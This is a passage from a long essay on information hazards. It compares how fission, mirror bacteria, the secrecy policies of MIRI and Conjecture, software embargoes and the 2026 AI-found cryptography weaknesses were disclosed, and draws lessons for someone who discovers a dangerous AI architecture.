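In the second half of 2024, the scientists wrote a 299-page technical report and the shorter article for *Science*. They briefed the White House, US security agencies, research funders, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore. According to Glass, they also reached the Chinese government indirectly. A few weeks before publication, he told the security committee of a synthetic biology consortium about the work, under an embargo. The 38 authors went public on 12 December.

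The private stage therefore lasted nearly three years from the dinner with Relman, and none of these accounts mentions a damaging leak. That is encouraging, but the people who were told had little temptation to misuse the information. Esvelt had given them a reason to stop work on mirror bacteria, which were already a known idea, offered no obvious way to make a fortune, and could not yet be built.

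### Why they published, and the case against it

The group did not publish instructions for making a mirror bacterium, which nobody has, but it described the main technical obstacles and how scientists might overcome them. In the technical report, it acknowledged that publication would inevitably draw attention to a destructive possibility. It went ahead because it thought well-meaning scientists were likely to create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody warned them, and because it thought society had time to set up barriers. Success within a decade, it judged, would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people and a large budget.

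Bostrom's attention hazard is a fair objection to this. A malicious reader who had never considered mirror bacteria now has a long report by eminent scientists on how dangerous they could be. The geneticist George Church, one of the 38, told Harvard Magazine that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from the published work.

The group replied that such people could do very little with the idea in the near term, whereas the warning would discourage the funders and scientists who might unwittingly help them. *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology* adds that a mirror pathogen would be harder to engineer as a weapon than an ordinary one, so the main danger comes from peaceful research. I am less reassured about the longer term, because the obstacles will shrink as technology improves and nobody can withdraw the report.

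A reader of *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*, the announcement on a forum for effective altruists, saw another benefit in now having at least one bad case that everyone could discuss. Biosecurity researchers keep so much to themselves, the reader said, that outsiders struggle to judge how serious the risks are.

### What has followed since 2024

By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders have said they won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026, scientific advisers to the UN Secretary-General published a brief on the risks. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss the subject further.

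Governments have moved more slowly. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford et al., 2026) found in July that they had not yet set out policy responses, and that few people outside specialist circles knew about the problem. Even at a large synthetic biology event in Paris in October 2025, Zadeh saw a poll showing that most of the audience at a talk on mirror life had barely heard of it. Publication seems to have attracted less attention than either its supporters or its critics expected.

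Some scientists still reject the warning. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly with ordinary life for food, and fears that early restrictions will prevent useful discoveries. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to build a mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, because it could help to produce new drugs. Adamala would stop short of building one, because it would remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. The 2024 authors agreed that nobody should build mirror bacteria, but scientists still disagree about which steps towards them are acceptable.

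In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties now because these take a long time. Their main points, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, include working with China and avoiding secrecy, which they call "infeasible and destabilizing". However, RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, a project on the technical steps that could lead to mirror life, still aims to minimise information hazards.

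### How an AI architecture compares

| | Fission in 1939 | Mirror bacteria in 2022–2024 | A dangerous AI architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival | Strong, because of Nazi Germany | Weak | Strong among companies and governments |
| Gain from building | Energy and a decisive weapon | Knowledge and some drugs, mostly available by other means | Possibly enormous wealth and power |
| Possible builders | A few states | A few large scientific programmes | A few companies, or thousands of groups if it needs little computing power |
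| Time available | Six weeks from Szilard's letter to the first French paper, six years to the bomb | Probably at least a decade | Anything from months to decades |

An AI architecture looks much more like fission than like mirror bacteria in the rivalry around it and the potential gain from building it. Szilard feared the bomb more than almost anyone, but he urged the United States to work on it because he feared a German bomb more. A safety researcher who believes that a reckless company or a hostile government is close to developing the same architecture could reason the same way. The people Esvelt confided in had no such rival in mind, so they could give up mirror cells without worrying that someone else would gain an advantage.

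The case resembles mirror bacteria in that many of the likely builders of a dangerous architecture mean well, and some might stop if a colleague they respected showed them a danger they had overlooked. Relman could get leading scientists in several fields to listen to him, whereas Szilard could not get Joliot to listen. An unknown discoverer might therefore do better to convince one widely trusted researcher than to write to five strangers. The mirror-life group also needed immunologists to see a problem that synthetic biologists had missed. A discoverer who tells only machine-learning specialists could miss something similar, although consulting each extra speciality means telling another person.

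Neither comparison holds for what a confidant learns from the warning. Relman could explain why mirror bacteria would be dangerous without knowing how to make them. An AI architecture is usually dangerous because its design works, so a confidant who has heard enough to check the warning may also know enough to start building it.

It is also harder to check whether an AI architecture is dangerous, because testing one usually means building an early version of it. Fermi could count neutrons without making a bomb, and the biologists could test their fears against decades of published research on immune systems.

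Physical obstacles also gave the physicists and biologists time that an AI discoverer may not have. Even with a complete design, a state needed huge factories to produce uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and a mirror bacterium will require molecules that few laboratories can make. Journal editors could hold back fission papers and research funders can refuse to support mirror life, but an AI company needs neither a journal nor a grant. Governments could watch the few organisations that have enormous data centres, but that would not help with an architecture that runs on ordinary hardware.

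## What secrecy policies did to safety research at MIRI and Conjecture

The physicists and biologists each had one discovery to worry about, but two AI safety organisations made secrecy a normal condition of their research. MIRI announced in 2018 that it would keep most of its results to itself, and in 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, published detailed rules for handling dangerous ideas. Both were protecting whole research programmes, which is harder than protecting a single design, but their experience shows how AI researchers are affected when they can talk only to a small circle.

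### MIRI's 2018 policy

Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update* (2018) that under MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, most results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous research.

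Part of what MIRI kept secret resembled a new architecture. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which improves a network through many small adjustments. MIRI's researchers wanted a different foundation that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. Soares thought a successful theory might give AI developers ideas, even though he wasn't trying to beat ordinary machine learning on speed or efficiency.

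Soares thought MIRI should publish its discoveries widely if they were like interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result and makes computations more trustworthy but not faster. But they might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Publishing something like that might do harm. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance what a given insight would lead to, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

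MIRI also expected secrecy to make its researchers more productive. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves flinching from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone understood that nothing they said would be shared outside. Researchers told privately about a dangerous architecture might benefit in the same way. But the only evidence for this is the researchers' own reports, and retreats may help for other reasons. MIRI later observed that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, partly because they are short and novel.

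Soares thought outsiders would miss little at first. He compared early ideas to Michael Faraday's rambling notebooks on electricity, and thought most scientists could wait until somebody turned those into James Clerk Maxwell's equations. He still expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to assess recruits, raise money and get feedback, and researchers elsewhere would miss insights they could have used.

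### What the secret research produced

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to die soon. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted him saying that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different projects. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

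Secrecy may have contributed to the failure, but Soares did not blame it, and ambitious research often fails when done openly too. The clearer harm is that secrecy kept other people from learning from the failure. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes some research areas where nobody really knows what MIRI has tried, or why it did or didn't work. A new researcher could spend a year on an approach that MIRI had already abandoned.

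The policy always allowed exceptions. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, a new recruit reports agreeing with MIRI that their own research could stay public. MIRI also published theoretical work in 2020, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents, but warned that its public output was unrepresentative and that most of its other research was also secret by default.

MIRI then moved away from the kind of work its secrecy policy was for. In January 2024 it said it had made policy and public communication its priorities, because it doubted that alignment research would succeed in time and had found politicians more receptive than it expected. MIRI needs a large audience to persuade governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, so most of its work no longer benefits from secrecy.

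### What researchers said about working there

Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes secrecy that began before the public announcement, since she worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She writes that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that somebody had a secret project. They were supposed to discuss their work with an executive instead, who could connect people with similar projects. She says someone also discouraged her from publishing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, arguing that serious discussion of the subject would make AI arrive sooner.

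Readers disagreed about the rule against asking. One thought it was "nuts" to restrict conversation among the people MIRI trusted to understand the danger. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies tell people only what their work requires, because even trustworthy people make mistakes. One response was that researchers could have admitted to having a secret project without saying which one, and that this would have revealed almost nothing. That seems a better rule, and Conjecture later adopted something close to it.

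Taylor also described a severe mental health crisis in late 2017, and suggested that her fears reflected a year of warnings that careless writing could destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that a separate social circle had more to do with the breakdowns she described than MIRI did, though he admitted he didn't have hard evidence for every point. Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Outsiders can't settle what caused her illness, but a discoverer should recognise that a secret about the end of the world could be a heavy burden for a confidant, especially one who can't discuss it with a friend or therapist.

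Secrecy was still causing difficulties in 2022 and 2023, when Thomas Kwa worked on a small MIRI team. According to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023), Soares mentored the team by talking to it for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. The team shared little because it feared that a way of thinking it had learned from him would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI. Kwa later concluded that the team had too little evidence for this fear and should have shared more.

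In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa roughly estimated the risk. He gave perhaps a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful enough to matter. If it was, he put the chance that it would spread at about 15% if the team was careful, or 50% if it talked to many people but published nothing. Multiplying these gives an overall risk of about 2% with care and 7.5% without. Kwa, who had been told about the ideas in confidence, had earlier put the first figure at 45%, which would make the risks about 7% and 22.5%. His lower opinion of the ideas therefore cut the estimated risk by two-thirds.

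Soares replied that he had only thought he might have ideas that could speed up AI, and that most ideas don't work. He said he had made the privacy agreement with one member of the team, Vivek Hebbar, and that the others owed their discretion to Hebbar's judgement rather than to him. He conceded that they might not have understood this. The team may therefore have kept quieter than he wanted. Another commenter had heard that MIRI's confidentiality norms were "fairly paralyzing for some people". A discoverer could avoid some of this by writing down what the confidants may discuss, and with whom.

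### How Conjecture's labels worked

Conjecture had links to EleutherAI, an open online research community where people had found dangerous ideas tricky to handle. Conjecture's detailed *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applied to anything that might speed up AGI, from code that trains networks faster to letting outsiders know that Conjecture was interested in a published technique for doing so. Revealing that interest is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

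The policy was based on a calculation of how likely a group is to keep secrets. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. It drops to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if it is 90%.

When a project began, its leader met the "infohazard coordinator", Conjecture's chief executive Connor Leahy. They discussed what the project covered, what people had already written about it, who knew about it and who needed to know. Then they gave the project one of three labels.

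| Label | Who may know | How to tell someone new | How to make it more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named people on a written list, who may include outsiders | Ask the project leader, then give every member a chance to object; the coordinator settles disputes and has a veto | Every member and the coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and one other safety organisation | Check which groups already know, discuss the risks with the new person, and tell colleagues afterwards | Every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
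| Public | Anyone | Use discretion | Not applicable |

The outsiders Conjecture was considering included Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Members of a secret project could say that they had one, but could tell others more only if the project's members had agreed in writing. They were supposed to share information by talking and avoid writing it down, except for the list of who knew. Conjecture admitted that keeping this list was a minor security risk, but thought it necessary for coordination.

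Conjecture would fire any employee who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders. Leahy would judge whether a leak was deliberate, or a colleague would if Leahy was the suspect. Conjecture promised to be lenient about mistakes so that people would report them. Between organisations, it relied mostly on reputation. Anyone who leaked an agreed secret would find their name "forever tarnished", and Conjecture thought this was enough because alignment was a small field.

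The threat of a damaged reputation is a weak deterrent to the leaks a discoverer should fear most. It works only if others can work out who leaked, though a written list narrows down the suspects. It also matters less to a confidant who is leaving for a well-paid job building AI, or to a whistleblower whom colleagues would admire. The policy was not presented as a defense against spies. Its main purpose was to prevent accidental leaks, and the lists and labels look sensible for that purpose.

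The published policy describes how Conjecture meant to work, but not whether it succeeded. The company planned to review the rules every quarter and to write better guidance on labels after a trial of a few months. Outsiders would struggle to judge the results, because they could not know how many secret projects there were or how many secrets had leaked.

### The case for more secrecy

In 2024 a LessWrong post argued that alignment researchers should go much further and share nearly all their ideas about AI only with trusted colleagues. The author saw AI safety as a race against AI builders, who have far more people and money, so a finding that helps safety does no good overall if it helps builders more. The author thought that almost no research helped only safety, because a design for a safe system is usually a few changes away from an unsafe one. The author also thought that repeating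 known ideas could do harm by making them more widely known, even if an idea only moved from 85% to 87% of the way to being common knowledge.

Someone replied that ideas are easy to come up with but builders don't know which ones work, and that they ignore most suggestions unless somebody respected endorses them or shows strong results. If so, talking carelessly about an untested architecture is less dangerous than it sounds.

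Another commenter assumed that ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe, and that both groups are equally good at research. Even if every safety researcher switched sides, capabilities work would then speed up by only about 10%. If secrecy halved the pace of safety research, it would do far more harm than it could prevent. Someone replied that safety work can help builders out of proportion to its size, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the example Pachocki later used, but the commenter doubted it. The arithmetic is a good argument against hiding ordinary research, but it has little bearing on a design that one person has singled out as exceptional.

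Under the "nobody cares" model, a middle position on the forum, publishing an alignment idea is usually safe because hardly anyone who builds AI will notice it. One researcher saw a difficulty with this model. Alignment needs more people, many of them from mainstream computer science, and the field must offer recognition to attract them, but the better it does this, the more people will care about its ideas. Someone else pointed out that future AI systems will have time to read everything, including what people ignored, but thought this might help on balance by making those systems better at alignment research.

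### The case against, tested on the two organisations

A researcher who once favoured secrecy norms came to oppose them in all but exceptional cases after seeing how they worked in practice. The researcher lists several ways they go wrong but does not name the organisations the examples come from.

First, people who hide an idea get no feedback on it. The critic had often heard of supposedly dangerous ideas and eventually learned that they had been in the published literature for years, with mixed results. People who have decided not to pursue an idea see little point in a long search for earlier versions, so they never learn that it was already published. MIRI had predicted this loss of feedback, and Kwa's experience fits the pattern, since in hindsight he thought the danger was smaller. Conjecture acknowledged in its policy that asking many people about one's work "helps a lot" and that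 most ideas are valuable only when shared. Yet it required outside opinions only when a private project was about to become public, so a team might not learn until then that the project had never needed to be secret.

Outsiders also can't check claims about secret work. In 2018 they could not test MIRI's optimism about research that it largely gave up two years later. MIRI openly admitted the failure, which counts against the idea that it used secrecy to hide its failures. The problem returned when a potential donor, in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, asked what MIRI's past projects had achieved and cost. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that secrecy was not why MIRI published no complete list, and that it preferred donors who would back unusual experiments without a detailed justification for each. In his personal view, one large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the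 right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

The critic's third complaint is that people can gain status without risk by claiming to have a dangerous idea, because nobody can show that the idea is worthless. Conjecture's rules made such claims easy, since anyone could ask for a project to be secret and Leahy had to justify a refusal. But under the same rules, people were not supposed to volunteer that they were keeping a secret, which removed much of the opportunity to show off. Taylor's account supports the complaint only slightly. Somebody in the community once told her that if she doubted AGI would come soon, she must think herself a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. That remark is more about deference to a leader than about secrecy, although secrecy makes a leader's judgement harder to question.

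Secrecy also hurts newcomers, who can't build on work they can't read. One reader of the 2024 post asked how people can establish themselves as researchers if they don't publish. MIRI expected secrecy to make recruiting and fundraising harder. Fundraising had not become harder by the end of 2020, when MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser. But MIRI already had a reputation and loyal donors, which a new organisation or an unknown researcher would not have.

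The critic would let people call an idea hazardous only with strong evidence that it improves AI more than a typical conference paper does, works in real systems at scale, isn't already well known and has no special value for safety. This would prevent most false alarms, but somebody would have to build a dangerous architecture at scale before keeping it secret. The critic accepts that a person who stumbles on a way to train AI a hundred times faster should generally not share it.

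### Proposals for a private research space

The 2024 post conceded that trusted researchers had nowhere to share ideas privately, and advised them to keep quiet in the meantime. One reader suggested a forum that would record who opened each sensitive post and freeze the account of anyone who read suspiciously many, but someone objected that a reader could take screenshots. Another reader proposed encrypting every post so that only chosen people could read it. Someone replied that users of encrypted chat constantly lose their keys.

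An earlier proposal, on a forum for effective altruists, was for independent researchers to sign contracts promising not to disclose, publish or compete. In return, a safety organisation, or several together, would give them access to private research without employing them. The proposal's author noted that few good people might join, because academics need to publish, and that each person who did would add to the risk of a leak. Someone else had already taken a very similar plan to individual researchers and found that it didn't seem to solve a problem any of them had. The proposal's author replied that the field as a whole had the problem. That may be true, but it also helps explain why nobody was eager to sign up.

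Secrets are also harder to keep in a large group. Conjecture calculated that 100 members, each 99% reliable, would have only a 37% chance of keeping the space's secrets. One commenter argued that a community large enough to compete with AI companies would attract spies, and that dividing it tightly enough to keep them out would leave it too lifeless to solve anything. The commenter later softened this view. The most practical suggestion was for researchers to form small groups that stay together, share ideas internally and release results gradually, which is roughly what MIRI and Conjecture already were.

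### Why the benefits are hard to see

The drawbacks of secrecy at MIRI are on record, mostly in accounts by MIRI and people who worked there. Nobody can point to a dangerous system that its secrecy prevented. If the policy worked perfectly, a builder somewhere failed to have an idea, which looks the same as if the idea had been worthless. The failure of MIRI's main secret project makes it more likely that the ideas were worthless, but Soares was unsure whether the theory was at fault.

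Kwa's estimates show that one organisation can learn little from its own history. About two in 100 teams like his would do harm if they were careful, and seven or eight if they were talkative. A single team of either kind would probably see no harm and could conclude that its approach had been right. Conjecture has the same problem, and so will a discoverer who tells five people and hears nothing more.

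A discoverer can avoid some of the documented problems, because one design is much easier to isolate than a research programme. The confidants can still publish their other work and talk freely among themselves. They can also search the literature for the idea before treating it as a secret, which by the critic's account would often show that secrecy is unnecessary.

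## Embargoes, staged disclosure and other formal channels

MIRI and Conjecture each wrote their own secrecy rules and relied on their staff to follow them. People who find flaws in software have common rules for reporting them, which work between strangers and even rival companies. A similar procedure for dangerous AI architectures might spare a discoverer some guesswork about whom to trust.

Good rules would probably lower each confidant's leak rate, but telling fewer people can help more. In the earlier calculation, with five confidants and nobody else close to the idea, rules that halved the leak rate would lower the necessary cut in danger from 63% to 48%. Telling only one person, with no rules, would lower it to 27%.

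### How software embargoes work

Someone who finds a software flaw usually reports it privately to the maker. The maker confirms it and writes a patch, and the two sides agree on a publication date. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo. When the embargo ends, the maker releases the patch, and the finder publishes the details and gets the credit. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can share the report among them.

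The finder of a software flaw normally sets a deadline after which they will publish it, because some makers would otherwise ignore the report. The CERT Coordination Center's standard limit is 45 days, and Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws, allows 90. A discoverer who fears an AI architecture can't use the threat of publication, since carrying it out would cause the harm they want to prevent.

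Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors, show that an embargo can break without anyone deliberately violating it. To save time, processors predict upcoming instructions and run them early. Wrong predictions leave traces that a malicious program can use to work out passwords and other private data. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found it independently. The companies planned to announce it on 9 January 2018.

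Operating system makers needed those months to prepare fixes, but Linux developers do most of their work in public. Late in 2017 outsiders noticed them rushing through a major change that would slow computers down and giving little explanation for it. On 26 December an AMD engineer publicly proposed exempting AMD's chips from the change, and mentioned the kind of early guessing that made other chips vulnerable. The Register reported an Intel design flaw on 2 January. The next day a researcher in Amsterdam showed that he had reproduced one of the attacks, and Google and the other discoverers published their findings six days earlier than planned.

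The embargo held for 216 of its planned 222 days, even though many rivals shared the secret. It broke because the fix revealed what it was for. Safety researchers who prepared openly for a secret architecture could reveal it in the same way. The embargo also left out some defenders. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not warned the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke.

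### Why an architecture has no patch

AI researchers have borrowed these practices. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages over the next nine months and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from the security profession. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own copy to show that the delay was futile. One of them pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month.

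In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that AI researchers were too quick to adopt the conclusions of computer security. Telling people about a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, and because a patch usually takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically.

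Defenders gain less from disclosure when the remedy is expensive or doesn't exist. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, since the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a shelter against a nuclear attack.

A dangerous architecture falls between the locks and the centrifuge, since safety researchers can learn from the design but have no patch to distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe write mainly about deliberate misuse, but in an appendix on accidents they suggest that the main remedy is to fix the technology itself, perhaps before publishing it. For an architecture, that would mean finding a safer version, but the least careful builders would be the least likely to use a version that ran more slowly.

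Shevlane and Dafoe also expect disclosure to be most helpful to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A new scientific insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it, working code to less skilled users, and trained weights to people who can't afford to train a model. These differences are a good argument for disclosing in stages. A discoverer could give a confidant the test results first, then a sketch of the architecture, and the code only if the work requires it. However, the confidants most able to build the architecture from a sketch are experts at AI companies.

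Their advice on rediscovery is more debatable. They accept that publication does less damage if attackers would have found the idea themselves, but they reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", because if everybody reasoned that someone else was about to publish, everybody would publish. This is sensible for a committee that sets rules. But a lone discoverer can't decide for the whole field, and would misjudge the consequences of their own choice by ignoring a rival who really is about to publish.

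### What could play the part of a patch

A new alignment method, an agreement between AI companies or a law could each provide part of the protection that a patch provides for software. All of them have taken much longer than the few weeks a software patch often needs.

| Substitute for a patch | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment method | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from the 2017 paper that applied it to deep learning to OpenAI's first widely used models trained with it, in January 2022 | About four and a half years |
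| Agreement between companies | Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks by a summit in February 2025 | Nine months, and not all of them met the date |
| State law | California's SB 53, on the most advanced AI models, from its introduction in January 2025 to taking effect in January 2026 | One year, after the governor had vetoed an earlier bill |
| International law | The European Union's AI Act, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024 | Over three years, with most duties starting later |

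The agreement was the quickest option but also the weakest, because each company set its own limits and could change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A law can bind companies that would never volunteer, but only within its territory. Both the agreement and a law would have to cover a property such as readable reasoning, rather than the secret design itself. An alignment method can be specific to the design, but researchers may not find one.

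If builders are two years away, the discoverer might hope for an agreement or a state law, but would need luck to get a new alignment method. With only six months, none of the three is likely to arrive in time.

### The cryptography disclosures of late 2026

AI companies faced a similar decision about whom to tell when their models began finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects online data. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. These first findings were easy to handle because neither attack affected any system in use. HAWK's designers later withdrew it.

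In November and December, two further sets of findings became confused with each other. One was a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a newer kind meant to resist quantum computers. According to CNN's *Inside the ‘horrible game of telephone’ that set off panic*, an Anthropic employee posted the 283-page paper on 15 November in the Slack channel of about 20 leading cryptographers who were gathering at MIT, and asked them to share it only with close collaborators. The paper had no fixed publication date, and one of the cryptographers later complained that the timeline kept shifting.

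The research chief of an investment firm later searched social media for the source of the rumours. CoinTurk's *Bitcoin söylentisi günler içinde büyüdü, kanıt ortaya konmadı* reports that the earliest post found was also from 15 November. It was about a different system, which protects bitcoin payments, so it may have had nothing to do with the paper. Five days later, a researcher in a neighbouring field asked publicly whether anyone had found an attack on a particular lattice problem, which was much closer to the truth. By the end of the month, people were claiming that an AI company had broken RSA, which protects much of the internet.

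An attempt at a formal procedure made things worse. Cryptographers from the workshop had set up the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on disclosing such findings. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the group's nearly empty website on Sunday 29 November. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, and some readers took it as a hint of a major announcement.

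NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported the details first, citing three reviewers who spoke anonymously because the results were not yet public. Anthropic published the paper the next day. By then, security teams had spent a weekend preparing for a disaster, but the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains.

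The companies had taken the other, more serious findings to the US government. On Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies backed the advice. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, one of the eight: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that a British official confirmed on Thursday that the discovery was new and valid.

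ETV Bharat's *Why A Cybersecurity Scare Sent Bitcoin And Other Cryptocurrencies Down Sharply?* (2026) reported that Bitcoin fell from above $59,000 on Wednesday afternoon to $48,260 on Friday. On Friday evening, the investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers could efficiently solve any problem a quantum computer could. OpenAI's researchers denied it, but by Saturday the price was below $41,000. Financial Watch's *Bitcoin Falls as OpenAI Researchers Deny Viral Cryptography Claim* (2026) notes that the price was falling before Shkreli's post and nobody had identified a specific trigger for Friday evening's drop.

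On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

### What became known anyway

The methods seem to have stayed secret, at least in the first few days, but rivals now know that AI models can find weaknesses of this kind, and that two companies did so separately within months. They also know that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics of algorithms in current use, and that the new post-quantum standards don't share them. Press reports narrowed the search further. Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) cited sources who said that RSA-2048,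 the common form of RSA, was not in urgent danger. Traders began to guess, without evidence, that the weakness was in one particular elliptic curve, another widely used tool.

OpenAI could safely deny Shkreli's claim because it was false. But if a company denies every false rumour, outsiders can infer that a rumour it doesn't deny is true. People told privately about an architecture would therefore do better to agree at the start never to comment on any rumour.

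The two cases don't allow a fair comparison of formal and informal channels, even though the Slack message led to rumours and the government kept the methods quiet. The cryptographers at MIT had less reason to be careful because they knew that their paper was harmless in practice. Some of the rumours may also have started with the serious findings, since one person who spread them claimed to have a friend with a source inside an AI company.

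Going to the government also had a drawback for the companies. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to have refused, arguing that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". The NSA also breaks codes, so it had a possible use for the weaknesses as well as a duty to get them fixed. A government told about a powerful AI architecture would have the same mixed interests.

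This case is a poor guide for AI architectures mainly because a replacement already existed. The US standards agency, NIST, had begun looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Installing them is still slow. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC (2026), wants the most urgent changes finished by January 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027. Bitcoin may struggle more because it has no chief executive who can order an upgrade. Similarly, nobody can order every AI builder to adopt a safeguard.

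The companies also had to publicly admit that the weaknesses existed, because thousands of organisations needed a reason to act. Very few people could do anything useful about an unbuilt architecture, so announcing that one exists would do little good, and it would prompt builders to look for it.

### Procedures proposed for AI ideas

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of practice with a procedure for deciding whether an idea is too dangerous to publish. Named reviewers would make the decision and set a date to revisit it, and the decision would go in a public log. The code also has a four-level scale of disclosure, so researchers who must withhold something can still reveal part of it.

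The re-evaluation date is the most useful feature for a discoverer. People asked to keep a secret indefinitely may each decide for themselves when the promise has expired, and a date gives them a reason to wait. Naming the reviewers makes them answerable for bad decisions, which Conjecture's labels did only inside one company, but it also helps spies choose targets. The public log is riskier. An entry recording that experts had restricted a new memory design would be a strong hint, so for an architecture the log would have to be vague or appear years later.

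Navaie's main concern is whether outsiders can check claims about AI safety. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its central claim. The procedure is therefore better suited to researchers who cite danger as a reason to withhold evidence than to an unknown person with a frightening idea. It is also still a proposal. Navaie tried the code's scoring system on eight papers, but scoring a finished paper is much easier than settling an ongoing dispute about secret information.

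A LessWrong commenter advised anyone who thinks they have built an AGI to email one person at each of up to three leading safety organisations, with precise details of what convinced them, including scores on named tests at several model sizes, the computing budget and how the model behaved during training. The commenter thought such an email would show that the sender was not a crank, with little risk of spreading the idea, and would waste little of the researchers' time if the sender was a crank. Another commenter recommended going through mutual acquaintances or asking for a video call.

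One suggested measure was pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent, the calculation is the same as for the ten confidants who might each act alone, so a model that solves a problem 5% of the time would score 40% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The score therefore means little unless the discoverer also reports k.

The limit of three organisations is sensible, but writing to one at a time would be safer. If nobody else is close to the discovery, three confidants who know the design must cut the danger by 52% to justify telling them, nearly twice the cut needed from one confidant. Test results alone reveal less than the design, but good scores that keep improving with size would still be a strong hint to a builder. The advice also assumes the discoverer has already built something, so it doesn't help someone with only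 a sketch.

### Showing results without the design

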